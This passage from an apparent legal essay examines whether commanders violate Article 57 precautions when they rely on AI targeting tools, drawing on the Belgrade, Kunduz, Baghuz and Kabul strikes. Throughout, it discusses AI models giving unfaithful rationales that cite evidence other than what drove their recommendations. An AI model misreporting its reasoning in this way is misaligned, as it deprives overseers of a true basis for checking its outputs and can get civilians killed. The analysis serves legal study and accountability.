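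The commentary is influential but not binding. It was written to explain the Protocols from their text and drafting records, and states never adopted its explanation. Article 57 itself contains no reference to slight doubt or a serious check, so the passage's authority depends on whether it correctly interprets the words "everything feasible to verify".

A commander who must try to resolve even slight doubts can still attack, because Article 57 requires only what is feasible. The search can stop when time or aircraft run out. Quéguiner, in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the rules on precautions are flexible because mistakes are inevitable, but are still clear standards of conduct. Under Britain's declaration, only "substantial doubt" triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. The passage is compatible with this because a smaller doubt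 can require another look without requiring the commander to call off the attack.

Britain's 2004 manual similarly says that a commander who makes reasonable efforts to gather intelligence, reviews it and concludes in good faith that a target is military does not automatically break the law if the target turns out to be civilian. Neither text specifies what counts as a serious check or a reasonable effort, so the best guide is how courts and investigators have treated commanders who relied on bad information.

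### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens and injuring about 15 other people. The CIA had proposed the intended target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. According to *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a summary of the newspaper's account by the media-watch group FAIR, the proposal came from a small CIA office that worked on weapons proliferation and had no expertise in targeting or in the Balkans.

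The report to the ICTY prosecutor, which also covered the Grdelica bridge, traces the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to an intelligence officer who had a street address and three maps. None of the maps showed the procurement agency he was trying to locate or the embassy's current location. The officer estimated the agency's position with land-navigation techniques that give only approximate locations and are unsuitable for aerial targeting, and nobody questioned the method.

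Other staff checked the coordinates on the target sheet against the databases, but those databases also had the embassy in the wrong place, and a mapping analyst had just entered some of the information they were checking. The committee called this process circular. Late in the planning, another intelligence officer happened to suspect that the building was the wrong one and tried to raise the concern, but it never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

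The committee had no doubt that the embassy was a civilian object, but it held that the aircrew bore no responsibility because others had given them the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to try to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from "officials of another agency". The United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six senior managers.

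This precedent is generous to commanders who rely on others, but the committee was deciding only whether to recommend a criminal investigation. It worked almost entirely from public documents and interviewed nobody who had directed the campaign or flown in it. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms. The committee therefore could do little to test what the senior leaders could have found out.

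Looking at the target in person would not necessarily have been safer. On 14 April 1999, NATO pilots near Djakovica in Kosovo attacked vehicles that looked like a military convoy to the naked eye from about 15,000 feet, but like tractors on the cockpit video. The vehicles were carrying refugees, and some 70 to 75 people died. At about 12:40 someone questioned whether Serb forces would travel in such a large convoy. The doubt reached someone who could act on it, and at about 13:00 an order suspended the attacks until someone could verify the target, but this was too late for most of the victims. The committee found no recklessness that would support criminal charges, and it noted the suspension in the airmen's favour.

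### The fuel tankers at Kunduz

On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river in northern Afghanistan. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base a few kilometres away, had American aircraft bomb the tankers early the next morning. He believed that everyone around them was an insurgent, but many were villagers who had come to collect fuel. The number of dead is still disputed, but Germany made payments for 91 people killed and 11 injured.

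Klein's evidence that no civilians were present came from one Afghan informant. His staff contacted the informant at least seven times that night to confirm it, but repeated calls to the same person would not have exposed a lie or an honest mistake. The informant's description of the scene matched the infrared video from the aircraft, which supported the parts of the report that the video could test. However, the video showed people only as warm shapes, so it could not show whether they were fighters or villagers.

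German federal prosecutors closed their criminal investigation in April 2010, mainly because Klein had been convinced that there were no civilians at the sandbank. Relatives of the dead then sued for compensation. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims, ruling that German state-liability law does not cover the armed forces' operations abroad. The court also came closer than almost any other to approving a commander's reliance on a report. It said that Klein had not breached his duties in any case, because after using the reconnaissance available to him he could not have recognised that civilians were there.

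Abdul Hanan, who lost two young sons in the strike, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the judges unanimously found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. They did not decide whether the strike was lawful, so the judgment does not establish that one informant is enough. The case does show the value of records, because investigators could test Klein's account of what he had believed against the radio traffic and thermal images from that night.

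Such litigation is unusual. In *Know Your Enemy*, a comparison of American, British and German targeting practice, Marchant (2019) attributes the German court cases to a political need to appear transparent about operations abroad. She describes Britain as the most secretive of the three countries.

### Baghuz and Kabul

For the two American cases, the only official findings come from the military's own reviews.

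On 18 March 2019, during the battle for Islamic State's last territory, at Baghuz in eastern Syria, an American ground force commander called in an air strike that killed civilians. Estimates of the civilian deaths range from four to 64. He had relied on assurances from the Syrian Democratic Forces, a local partner force, that the area contained no civilians. American special forces on the ground also reported seeing none, and nobody could make out any on the drone video. A four-star general who reviewed the strike in 2022 found no violation of the law of war and concluded that the commander had relied on inaccurate data "through no fault of his own".

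Three sources are better than Klein's one, but all three reported an absence of civilians. Not seeing civilians is good evidence that none are present only if the observer would probably have seen any who were there, and people sheltering from a battle are hard to see. RAND, an American research institute, later pointed out in a study of the fighting in Raqqa that the partner force probably gathered intelligence less rigorously than the coalition did, which could expose American forces to error or manipulation.

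On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed three adults and seven children. The team tracking the car of one of the adults, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, had mistaken him for an Islamic State suicide bomber. They told the officer with authority to approve the strike that they were "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat, based on its description, route and starting point. The Air Force inspector general later found that they had misinterpreted what they saw, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Margulies notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the inspector general also blamed a lack of high-resolution video. The review found neither misconduct nor negligence and recommended no disciplinary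 action.

Like the lorries and the intercept in the warehouse example, the car and its route were real, but the team drew the wrong inference from them. "Beyond reasonably certain" gave the approving officer a strong conclusion and no way to test it. To do that, he would have needed to ask what else could explain the same journey.

### What made reliance acceptable

In each of these cases the investigators excused people who could not have seen the mistake from their position, such as a bomber crew that could not resurvey Belgrade. Margulies argues the general point using the example of an intelligence service that wrongly lists someone as the operational leader of a terrorist group. A commander in the field cannot research every such person afresh, so although the mistake may have been preventable, knowledge of it was not "reasonably available" to him. Margulies applies the same reasoning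 to poor video. A planner may use it if nothing better is available, unless a reasonable commander would find it too unclear to tell fighters from civilians.

Questioning the source, as Klein did in repeated calls, also helped, and so did stopping when doubt arose. None of the findings excuses a decision-maker who ignored a specific warning. If commanders at Minab bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as some reports say, these cases offer them little protection.

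Only part of this helps the warehouse commander. His staff examined the cited footage and the message, which is more than the reviewers did in the Belgrade case. But finding the old target-list entry did not require a research project, and no other agency misled him, since his own force had chosen the tool and maintained the list.

The acquittals are also limited evidence of what Article 57 requires. Except in the German compensation ruling, the investigators were asking whether individuals deserved criminal charges or discipline. Article 57 demands more than avoiding crime, and courts have sometimes been stricter when the defendant was a state. *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin 2022) cites two examples.

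In 2004 a claims commission set up after the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia ruled on an Eritrean bombing raid that had hit civilians. The pilots and ground crew were "utterly inexperienced" and had prepared inadequately, and the commission found a "lack of essential care". Eritrea refused to disclose the relevant information it held, so the commission drew adverse inferences.

The other example, *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), concerned a peacetime operation and was decided under human rights law. British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, after being told that the three could set off a car bomb at the press of a button. There was no bomb in the car. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told, but still held the United Kingdom in breach, partly because the authorities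 had not made "sufficient allowances" for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. Peacetime law is stricter about killing than the law of attack, but the ruling shows how a court can excuse the person who relied on a report and hold the state responsible for the report's quality.

### The model and the analyst

Human analysts also give reasons that did not influence their judgments. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position.

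Lubin's account of Monte Cassino, the Italian abbey that the Allies bombed on 15 February 1944, shows the same thing happening in a headquarters. Senior officers had become convinced that German troops were inside, and supporting intelligence soon turned up. An American general flew over and thought he saw German uniforms on a washing line. Another general, who flew over several times, saw no sign of Germans and said his colleagues had been looking so long that they were "seeing things". The staff also had an intercepted message in which a German asked whether the "Abt" was in the monastery. The intelligence officer took "Abt", which means "abbot", for the abbreviation of a military unit and recorded the answer as yes. The full answer was that the abbot was there with the monks. The bombing killed no German troops and about 250 civilians who had taken refuge in the abbey.

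If the law tolerates reliance on people who reason like this, a model's unfaithful rationale cannot by itself make reliance on the model unlawful. The differences between a model and an analyst still matter, some more than others.

One difference is that an analyst can answer questions. At Monte Cassino a Colonel Hunt asked to see the whole intercept and found the mistranslation, though too late. If the warehouse recommendation had come from an analyst, the commander could have asked what first drew her attention to the building, and she might well have said that it was on the old list. She could also have forgotten or lied, but she would have had some memory of opening the file, and her colleagues could have contradicted her. A model will answer the same question fluently, but the models that Hao and colleagues questioned usually did not disclose what had changed their answers. The commentary's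 duty to call for additional information assumes that the source can supply it. A model can help by pointing an officer to more items in the file, but its account of its own reasons is too unreliable to count as a serious check.

In one respect, the model is easier to check than a human analyst. Staff can rerun it without the evidence it cited and see whether its answer changes, but an analyst can't forget what she has read. Rerunning the model requires access, time and some skill, and a headquarters that has bought a sealed commercial product may have none of these.

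Analysts and AI models both have track records, but the model's may be better documented. A force can test a model on hundreds of cases with known answers, while few analysts have had their success rate measured. But the version tested may not be the one in use, and the test conditions may have been very different. Staff also know things about a colleague that a test score would not show, such as that she is new to the region or has not slept. In the Belgrade case, anyone who knew that the CIA office had no targeting experience would have had reason to check its proposal more carefully.

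An analyst is also accountable for her errors, as the CIA's dismissed officer was, which gives her a motive to be careful. A model is not, but this difference probably matters least for the commander's own position, since radars and satellites can't be held accountable either and nobody thinks it unlawful to rely on them. However, officers treat a radar return as a reading from an instrument with a known error rate, while they treat an analyst's paragraph as an argument by someone who has considered the evidence, and a model's rationale reads like the analyst's paragraph. Until a force has tested whether the model's rationales are faithful, a commander has grounds to trust its recommendation only on its measured performance, as he would trust an instrument.

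The ability to say where the doubt lies matters more. A good analyst might write that the building appears on an old list, that nobody has confirmed the entry since, and that the lorries prove little. American intelligence agencies require something like this in writing, to help make accuracy checkable. Analysts often fall short of this because they tend to turn uncertain evidence into a yes or a no. A commander who reads that something is "likely" may also not know that in American usage the word covers probabilities as low as 55%. A model can express doubt too, and may do so more consistently, but doubts about the cited evidence do not help much when the recommendation rests on something else. If the warehouse model warned that the intercept was ambiguous, the commander would order a better translation, and the old entry would remain unexamined.

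The legally important question is whether the commander can find out what a conclusion is based on. He can usually learn this from an analyst, at least roughly, by asking, but with a model he needs the input file or a test. If he has neither, arguing that he relied on the model as he would on an analyst's report is a weak defence.

### The people who supply the intelligence

Every case above also involved people who had earlier drawn the map, translated the message or maintained the list. Article 57 hardly applies to them. Some scholars think its duty to verify binds all military personnel who can influence the decision to attack, but when Switzerland ratified the Protocol it limited the duty to commanders at battalion or group level and above. Lubin points out that even the broadest reading would not seem to cover a civilian agency that collected the information months earlier. So the law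 places most of the burden on a commander who seldom sees the raw intelligence and may not know how to assess it.

A 2017 American strike on a mosque complex near al-Jinah in Syria, which killed 38 people, illustrates this gap. Some members of the intelligence team knew that the site was religious, but the information reached neither the no-strike list nor the officer who approved the attack. US Central Command admitted procedural errors but concluded that the strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission of inquiry disagreed. The strike's legality depends largely on whether one considers what the approving officer knew or what his side knew.

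Lubin would examine the conduct of the whole side, including its intelligence agencies. His proposed "reasonable intelligence agency" standard would require a state to compensate victims if its agencies had been careless in producing the intelligence behind a strike. He hopes that guidance from the ICRC, military manuals and court rulings could gradually bring about this reform without a new treaty.

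The first of the standard's two main parts concerns verification. Agencies should have groups of analysts challenge an assessment before it goes out, and should be very cautious with new technology until it has a proven record. Lubin would also presume that a single source, such as aerial surveillance or intercepted signals, is not enough to justify an attack.

He would also hold agencies responsible for outdated files. In November 2019 an Israeli strike at Deir al-Balah in Gaza killed eight members of one family. The army had once designated the site as militant infrastructure, and nobody had checked whether it still was. Years earlier, the deputy commander of an Israeli air force squadron had explained in an interview that targets need rechecking every few months, because someone might empty a weapons store and open a kindergarten in it.

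The single-source presumption can fail when a rationale is unfaithful, because the rationale can make a recommendation based on one source look corroborated. In the warehouse example, the rationale cites two kinds of source, aerial footage and an intercept, and so appears to satisfy the presumption, but the recommendation came from one old entry. To be useful in such cases, the presumption would have to apply to whatever produced the recommendation, and the tool's supplier would have to show what that was.

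The second part of Lubin's standard would require agencies to document each step and, after a mistake, disclose enough for outsiders to assess it. For a language model, that would mean saving the exact input, the model version and the full output, so that an investigator could rerun it. A state that kept no such record, or refused to release it, might face adverse inferences like those drawn against Eritrea. Lubin accepts that some intelligence must stay secret, which could exempt states from much of the duty, since targeting files are among their most secret documents.

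Margulies thinks a weaker version of the duty already exists. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He reads "constant" to mean at every level and at all times, so a state must systematically try to fix faulty technology, poor training and flawed intelligence procedures. On this reading, the warehouse commander's government would have to keep its target list current and deal with known defects in its software, even if the commander did nothing wrong. Most writers apply constant care only to the planning of individual attacks. Margulies also concedes that the state need only act in good faith, which he calls a relaxed standard, and that the effort required varies with the state's resources.

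His argument has a firmer basis in the treaty, but Lubin's would do more for victims. Under either argument, a state could not treat a targeting model as an outside agency that supplied wrong information. The warehouse commander's own force installed the model, gave it the old entry and decided how much of its reasoning he would see.

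## Whether known unfaithfulness creates a duty to verify

A force that installs its own targeting model can find out how the model fails. Suppose that the warehouse commander had learned in training that the tool's rationales sometimes omit what produced its recommendations. His staff checked the lorry footage and the intercept and found both as described, and he approved the strike. The argument that he broke the law has four premises and a conclusion:

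1. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
2. A rationale that may be unfaithful cannot confirm the recommendation it accompanies.
3. The commander knew, or should have known, that this rationale might be unfaithful.
4. The staff could feasibly have made a further check.
5. A commander who relied on the rationale alone therefore failed to do everything feasible.

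The word "alone" matters here because the staff also checked the two cited facts. The argument therefore applies to their commander only if night traffic and one message were not enough to verify a rocket store. They were not enough unless a launch was imminent.

### The target and the tool

Article 57 requires an attacker to verify "the objectives to be attacked" and does not mention software. A commander could argue that he has to examine the building but not how a model reached its answer. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, reads the duty more broadly. Wolf divides the use of an AI decision support system into stages, including choosing a method for telling targets from civilians, choosing the features it looks for, applying it, and locating the target. A mistake at any stage can kill the same civilians, so the duty to verify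 must cover every stage. Otherwise a force could meet the duty by studying a factory carefully, then bomb from so high that the pilots could not tell it from the civilian factories nearby.

The argument against the warehouse commander works even if Article 57 covers only the building. A staff that does not know what the recommendation rested on may not know which facts about the building it has failed to examine. The commander's approval does not make up for this. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) that a person who authorises a target has not necessarily verified it, because a ready-made target profile can leave that person without the context needed to judge it.

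### Fallible sources

Maps go out of date, informants lie, and analysts misremember why they suspected a building. If the possibility of error disqualified a source, nobody could lawfully attack anything. A fallible source can still confirm a claim if it is clearly more likely to support the claim when the claim is true than when it is false. For a machine-written rationale, that difference is probably small. A rationale written to fit a claim adds little evidence for it, much like a second thermometer that someone has set to match the first.

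Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, contrasts AI with earlier military technology. Radar changed how forces recognised targets, but people still drew the conclusion at human speed. Summers writes that AI reaches the conclusion itself, faster than anyone can question it. An officer who reads a rationale therefore starts from the model's conclusion, and the reasons he might use to test it come from the same model.

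### A tool that is nearly always right

A more difficult objection accepts that the rationale is worthless as confirmation and denies that this matters. Suppose that tests in similar conditions show that the tool recommends 95% of real rocket stores and only 1% of ordinary warehouses. Its recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 95, and a staff that starts at 60% reaches

1.5 × 95 = 142.5, or a probability of 142.5/143.5 = 99.3%

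Few human sources are that good. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how, and Article 57 does not require a commander to know why a source is right. This part of the objection is correct. But a commander who relies on such a record is relying on the tests, and would have the same grounds for reliance without the rationale.

It is hard to know how far the record extends. Boothby (2026), in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black*, asks whether good test results are enough if a system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous results. If the model were copying old target-list entries, faithful rationales would reveal this before strikes went wrong.

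A good record also does not allow a commander to ignore other information. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, consider a system that can verify targets to the legal standard without human help. Even then, they argue, the commander must consider other information reasonably available to him, and his reliance on the system must be reasonable. The date on the old entry is such information.

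Someone must also have measured the error rate, a step Wolf treats as a precaution in its own right. Even a small error rate can mean many deaths. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, draw on press reports about Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to score Gaza residents by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group. By those accounts, it flagged as many as 37,000 men, and the army adopted it widely once it was right about 90% of the time. If both figures are correct, it could have wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. Israel's military called the reported figures baseless, according to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum.

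A tool's accuracy affects how much more the law requires. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, and compares halving a 20% error rate with halving a 1% rate. Over 1,000 recommendations, the first improvement prevents 100 mistakes and the second prevents five. A burdensome check might therefore be required only for the less accurate tool, while a search that takes minutes would be worthwhile for both.

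### General knowledge and doubt about this building

An officer has general knowledge of the defect if he knows that the tool's rationales are sometimes unfaithful. He has specific knowledge if he has reason to suspect that the rationale in front of him is unfaithful. He has constructive knowledge of a fact if the law treats him as knowing it because he should have known it.

The commander's lawyer would say that knowing the software's rationales can be unfaithful does not amount to doubt about this particular warehouse. Every target list contains errors, and a commander who knows this does not automatically doubt each entry. If a general warning about the software counted as doubt, the Protocol's presumption would protect every house the tool proposed as a target, and the force would have little reason to use the tool.

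That is right about the presumption, but the duty to verify applies to every attack, including attacks on targets that nobody doubts, so the commander has to check this warehouse even if he has no suspicion about it. Knowing that rationales can be unfaithful affects how much he can treat as already checked. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished evidence that a belief is false from evidence that undercuts one's reason for holding it. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you can no longer rely on how it looks, though you have not learned that it is white. Similarly, a general warning about rationales removes one reason for thinking that the staff had confirmed the rockets were there, without suggesting that the warehouse holds flour.

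How much the warning matters depends on how common the defect is. If the tool misreported its reasons once in ten thousand recommendations, a commander could reasonably ignore the risk, as he ignores that of a misprinted map. Nobody has published this rate for a targeting tool, and the laboratory results do not justify assuming it is that low.

### Equipment that the state has issued

Boothby, a retired air commodore who was deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, argues that a commander whose unit receives an AI decision-support system may assume that using it is lawful, just as soldiers do not review the legality of their own rifles. The commander's use must stay within any limits in the state's legal review or in the document setting out how the unit should use the system. Sari and Evans agree that commanders need not test systems personally and may rely on other people's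 expertise.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects a battalion commander to read machine-learning papers. But permission to use a tool is not evidence about a particular warehouse. The commander should also rely on the reviewers' work only for what they tested. If they measured the accuracy of the recommendations but not the faithfulness of the rationales, their work gives him no reason to trust the rationales.

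There may have been no legal review. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Sari and Evans, discussing a different rule, argue that a system that merely informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. If their reasoning also applies to Article 36, a state could field the warehouse tool without reviewing it. Scharf and Bazzy, by contrast, think tools such as Lavender require a review, although they accept that Article 36 does not bind Israel.

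Reviews can also go out of date. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that Maven began as a video analysis tool and that its operators later used it for targeting. They think a change like this calls for a fresh review. The article on The Cove suggests a further review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model.

Boothby would have testers establish whether a system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. Such a warning would help if an enemy had hacked the software. It might not help in the warehouse case, because a model that relies on an entry in its input and then writes a rationale about lorries may be working as designed.

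### Whether the staff could have checked

Sari and Evans concede that reviewing every output by hand would slow targeting to human speed and call into question the point of having the system. This is a real military disadvantage, and the word "feasible" allows a commander to consider it. But the warehouse staff did not need to redo the model's whole analysis, since searching their own target list would have taken minutes.

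A shortage of time is also a weaker excuse when the attacker created it. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse missing precautions. Better tools can also make more checks feasible, as *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues about software for authenticating images and other data. If the warehouse tool could easily rerun a recommendation without the cited evidence, the commander would have to explain why nobody ran that check.

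### Three views of the duty

Lawyers who accept the argument could still disagree about what knowledge of the defect adds.

On one view, known unfaithfulness adds no new duty, because Article 57 already requires verification. Sari and Evans make the clearest case for this, using a fictional example from a set of "AI Ethics Playing Cards" that a British defence laboratory helped develop. In the example, a commander orders an urgent strike recommended by an AI system. The data on civilian movements turn out to be flawed, and the attack causes excessive harm. Sari and Evans write that attacking without enough reassurance that the system's outputs met the legal standard would be "no better than flipping a coin". Under existing law, they argue, the commander could rely on the system if he had that reassurance, and otherwise he and his staff had to review the outputs themselves.

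In their fictional example, the system gave no clear rationale, and they count the commander's failure to understand its reasons against him. The warehouse commander, by contrast, had a clear rationale and understood it. Wolf, Boothby, and Assaad and Dorsey also concentrate on systems whose workings people cannot explain. None of them examines a system that gives a clear but wrong explanation. A commander who has learned to insist on an explanation may stop investigating once he has one.

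A second view is that knowing about the defect heightens the duty to verify. Scharf and Bazzy come close to this view in criminal law, where they think an operator's liability may depend on whether his reliance was justified given the AI's known limitations. Suppose a staff has one hour of drone time and two proposed targets, one from the model and one from an analyst whom they have questioned about her sources. Under a heightened duty, they would send the drone to the model's target. That seems sensible, though ordinary care would probably require the same. But a duty that grows with knowledge gives officials a reason not to test their tools. Constructive knowledge reduces this incentive, but someone would still have to prove what the missing tests would have shown.

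Under a stricter view, the rationale gets no weight until someone has checked it. An article in The Cove comes closest to this view, in a draft list of questions for a legal officer to ask before a strike. The first question is whether the target is lawful based on the verification the force holds, "independent of the AI". The article does not discuss unfaithful rationales, and there is little legal writing on them.

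A rule that commanders should give the rationale no weight as confirmation fits the experimental evidence fairly well. Commanders should still weigh the facts it cites and the tool's test record, and the rule should apply only to reasons for attacking. If a rationale mentions a school next door, the commander should act on that warning at once, whether or not the school influenced the model.

The view that there is no new duty best describes the law, since Article 57 already requires verification however convincing the case for an attack looks. But this view gives a staff little practical guidance. The rule about weight is more useful in a headquarters because it makes clear that reading a good explanation does not count as verification.

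### The warehouse at four levels of knowledge

Assume the old entry was out of date, the warehouse held flour, and the staff had a day to investigate but checked only the lorries and the message.

If nobody had yet discovered that rationales can be unfaithful, the commander could reasonably have taken two accurate citations as a sign that the model had assessed the building properly, and his mistake would be easier to excuse. He might still have breached Article 57, because searching one's own target list is an ordinary precaution that requires no knowledge of language models.

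A warning about unfaithful rationales might appear in the manual but not in the training course. If it was in the operating instructions for unit commanders, the law would probably treat a commander as knowing about it, since Boothby makes a commander's trust in issued equipment subject to the limits in such documents. If it was in an appendix that only the software team received, the commander has a good excuse, but the officers who designed the course do not.

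A commander who learned in training that the system could cite accurate evidence for a recommendation that rested on something else has a much weaker defence. Knowing this, he should have asked what else the file contained about the building. The question requires no technical skill, and an analyst could have answered it quickly.

Finally, suppose that before displaying the recommendation, the tool reran the model without the lorries or the intercept, got the same answer, and marked the rationale as unreliable. The commander still did not know the building was civilian, but he knew the model had a basis for its choice that he had not been shown. Striking without looking for that basis, when he had a day to do so, would be a clear breach. The 1987 Red Cross commentary calls for more information even when doubt is slight.

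The Cove proposes a milder flag for recommendations from models with suspect training data. The flag "does not stop the strike", but it changes the documentation required and can trigger a review afterwards. That may be reasonable for a general warning about a model, but it is not enough for a warning about a particular target, because a review after the strike comes too late to verify the target. However, if a flag appeared on half of all rationales, the commander would learn little more from it than from the training course, and officers would soon learn to ignore it.

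### Whose knowledge counts

When the training omits a warning that is in the manual, the force knows something that its commander does not. A court trying the commander would consider what he knew or should have known. But Article 91 of the Protocol makes the state responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, including whoever read the manual and wrote the course.

The duty to verify hardly applies to an officer who buys software. Human Rights Watch locates the failure earlier, when a state fields a system without understanding its behaviour well enough. In its view, such a state cannot comply with the law. The report to the ICTY prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia gives this view some support. In a passage Wolf quotes, it says that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. A senior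 commander who adds a language model to such a system should want to know how the model fails.

British policy supports the same conclusion. As Sari and Evans describe it, the British concept of human involvement in autonomous weapons includes the people who develop, test and review a system, as well as its operator. They use this to argue that commanders may rely on the testers' work. By the same logic, the state should have to treat what the testers knew as its own knowledge, including their warnings as well as any reassurance it cites in the commander's defence.

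The law is unsettled on whether known unfaithfulness creates a duty to verify. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026), Gary Corn, a former US Army lawyer, asks what precautions parties must take to ensure that their decision-support systems are reliable, but leaves the question open.

### Published findings and official principles

A government would struggle to argue in 2026 that nobody could have known AI rationales can be unfaithful. Researchers have published many experiments on unfaithful reasoning, and developers report the problem in their own models.

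Military benchmarks give further notice. *WARBENCH* (2026) describes a model's plan for an operation beside a hospital, which cited humanitarian law and presented withholding main-gun fire from the building as proportionate. The plan also ordered troops to shoot fuel cans on vehicles in the shared courtyard, and the explosion would probably have caused the mass casualties the plan was meant to avoid. A careful reader could spot this contradiction, unlike the omission in the warehouse rationale, but a defence ministry should still learn from it that legal language in an output is not a sign of compliance. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* found that the choice of model was the main predictor of legal risk, so tests of one model may be a poor guide to another.

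In December 2024, 159 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution affirming that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including design and testing. The political declaration on military AI calls for commanders to "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as making conscious decisions in context, informed by the system's function and the user's training on it. A commander whose training omitted a known defect is poorly prepared to make such a decision.

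The Pentagon adopted traceability as one of its AI principles in 2020, and NATO did the same in 2021. Broadly, it means that the relevant people should understand a system well enough for their role and be able to audit its methods and data. An audit log for the warehouse model would list the old entry among the inputs, so the staff could easily find it. But the log would also list the lorries and the message, and it would not show which input had produced the recommendation. A tool can therefore be traceable in this sense and still generate unfaithful rationales.

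These principles are not binding rules of war. They are useful mainly as evidence of what a government considered practicable. A government that has promised auditable systems cannot easily claim that an audit was impracticable. The principles also give commanders little detail. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the main British directive on military AI, and three on law. The Cove finds no published Australian standard for commanders deciding on an AI-generated target.

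### Breach, mistake and crime

If the attack breached Article 57, the state is responsible and may owe compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Sari and Evans hold that a mistake prevents a breach only if it was reasonable as well as honest.

Criminal law concerns what the individual intended and knew. Scharf and Bazzy ask whether relying on faulty AI intelligence was a reasonable mistake of fact. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), is on its face more favorable to defendants. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime, and the text does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who truly believed that the warehouse held rockets did not intend to attack a civilian object, however careless he was. But judges will be harder to persuade that he held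 the belief the more careless it was.

A negligent commander fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. The trained commander who forgot what he had learned about rationales was probably negligent. That could justify discipline or a charge under national military law, but it is not normally enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. A reckless commander notices a risk and unreasonably takes it. The commander who ignored the flag comes closest to recklessness, but a prosecutor would have to prove that he was aware of a serious risk that the building was civilian. He might have distrusted the rationale and still felt sure of the target because of the tool's test record.

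Courts also differ on whether recklessness is enough. The Galić judges accepted it for attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. In 2009, the ICC's pre-trial judges in the case of Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba read this requirement as excluding recklessness.

### The reforms that Scharf and Bazzy propose

Scharf and Bazzy fear that these rules will often leave nobody to punish. They want courts to adapt two existing doctrines rather than adopt strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. They reject strict liability because serious crimes have traditionally required moral blame and because the change would need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute.

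The first is command responsibility, under which a superior can be guilty if he knew or should have known of his subordinates' crimes and failed to act. Scharf and Bazzy would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure it was properly designed and tested, monitor it, and override it when necessary. The people responsible for the system would face discipline, and procurement officers and developers could count as commanders too. The "should have known" standard would also apply to officials who left a warning out of the training.

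A unit commander's duty would still be limited. The *Bemba* pre-trial decision makes a commander responsible only for failing to take measures "within his material possibility", and he cannot retrain a sealed commercial product. More fundamentally, the doctrine concerns crimes committed by subordinates. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent, so a model that mistakes a flour warehouse for a rocket store has not committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent. Courts would have to abandon the requirement of a subordinate's crime, which is a larger change than adapting the doctrine.

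Their other proposal extends accessory liability by treating AI as a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the ICC found guilty in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had knowingly helped the attackers, including by supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy would likewise hold responsible anyone who knowingly contributed to a system that made unlawful strikes likely. But the provision used against Katanga concerns a group acting with a common criminal purpose, and officers trying to hit rocket stores have no such purpose.

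They also argue that accessory liability would stop officials from avoiding knowledge of how their systems work. Whether it would depends on the mental state the rule requires. Officials who never ask would still be protected if the rule covered only knowing contributions. Extending it to people who should have known is hard to reconcile with the Rome Statute's emphasis on intent and knowledge.

The proposals have more force for officials than for the warehouse commander. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that analysts using Lavender often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male, under a procedure the army had approved. Israel disputes this account. If it is accurate, a prosecutor who charged only the analysts would miss the people who decided that 20 seconds was enough.

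## What counts as an independent check, and when it is not feasible

An independent check is a test of the target's status whose errors do not share a cause with the recommendation's errors. An officer who spends an hour on a target instead of 20 seconds will still miss a mistake if every source he consults contains it, so verification depends on where his information comes from as well as how long he looks.

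### Shared causes of error

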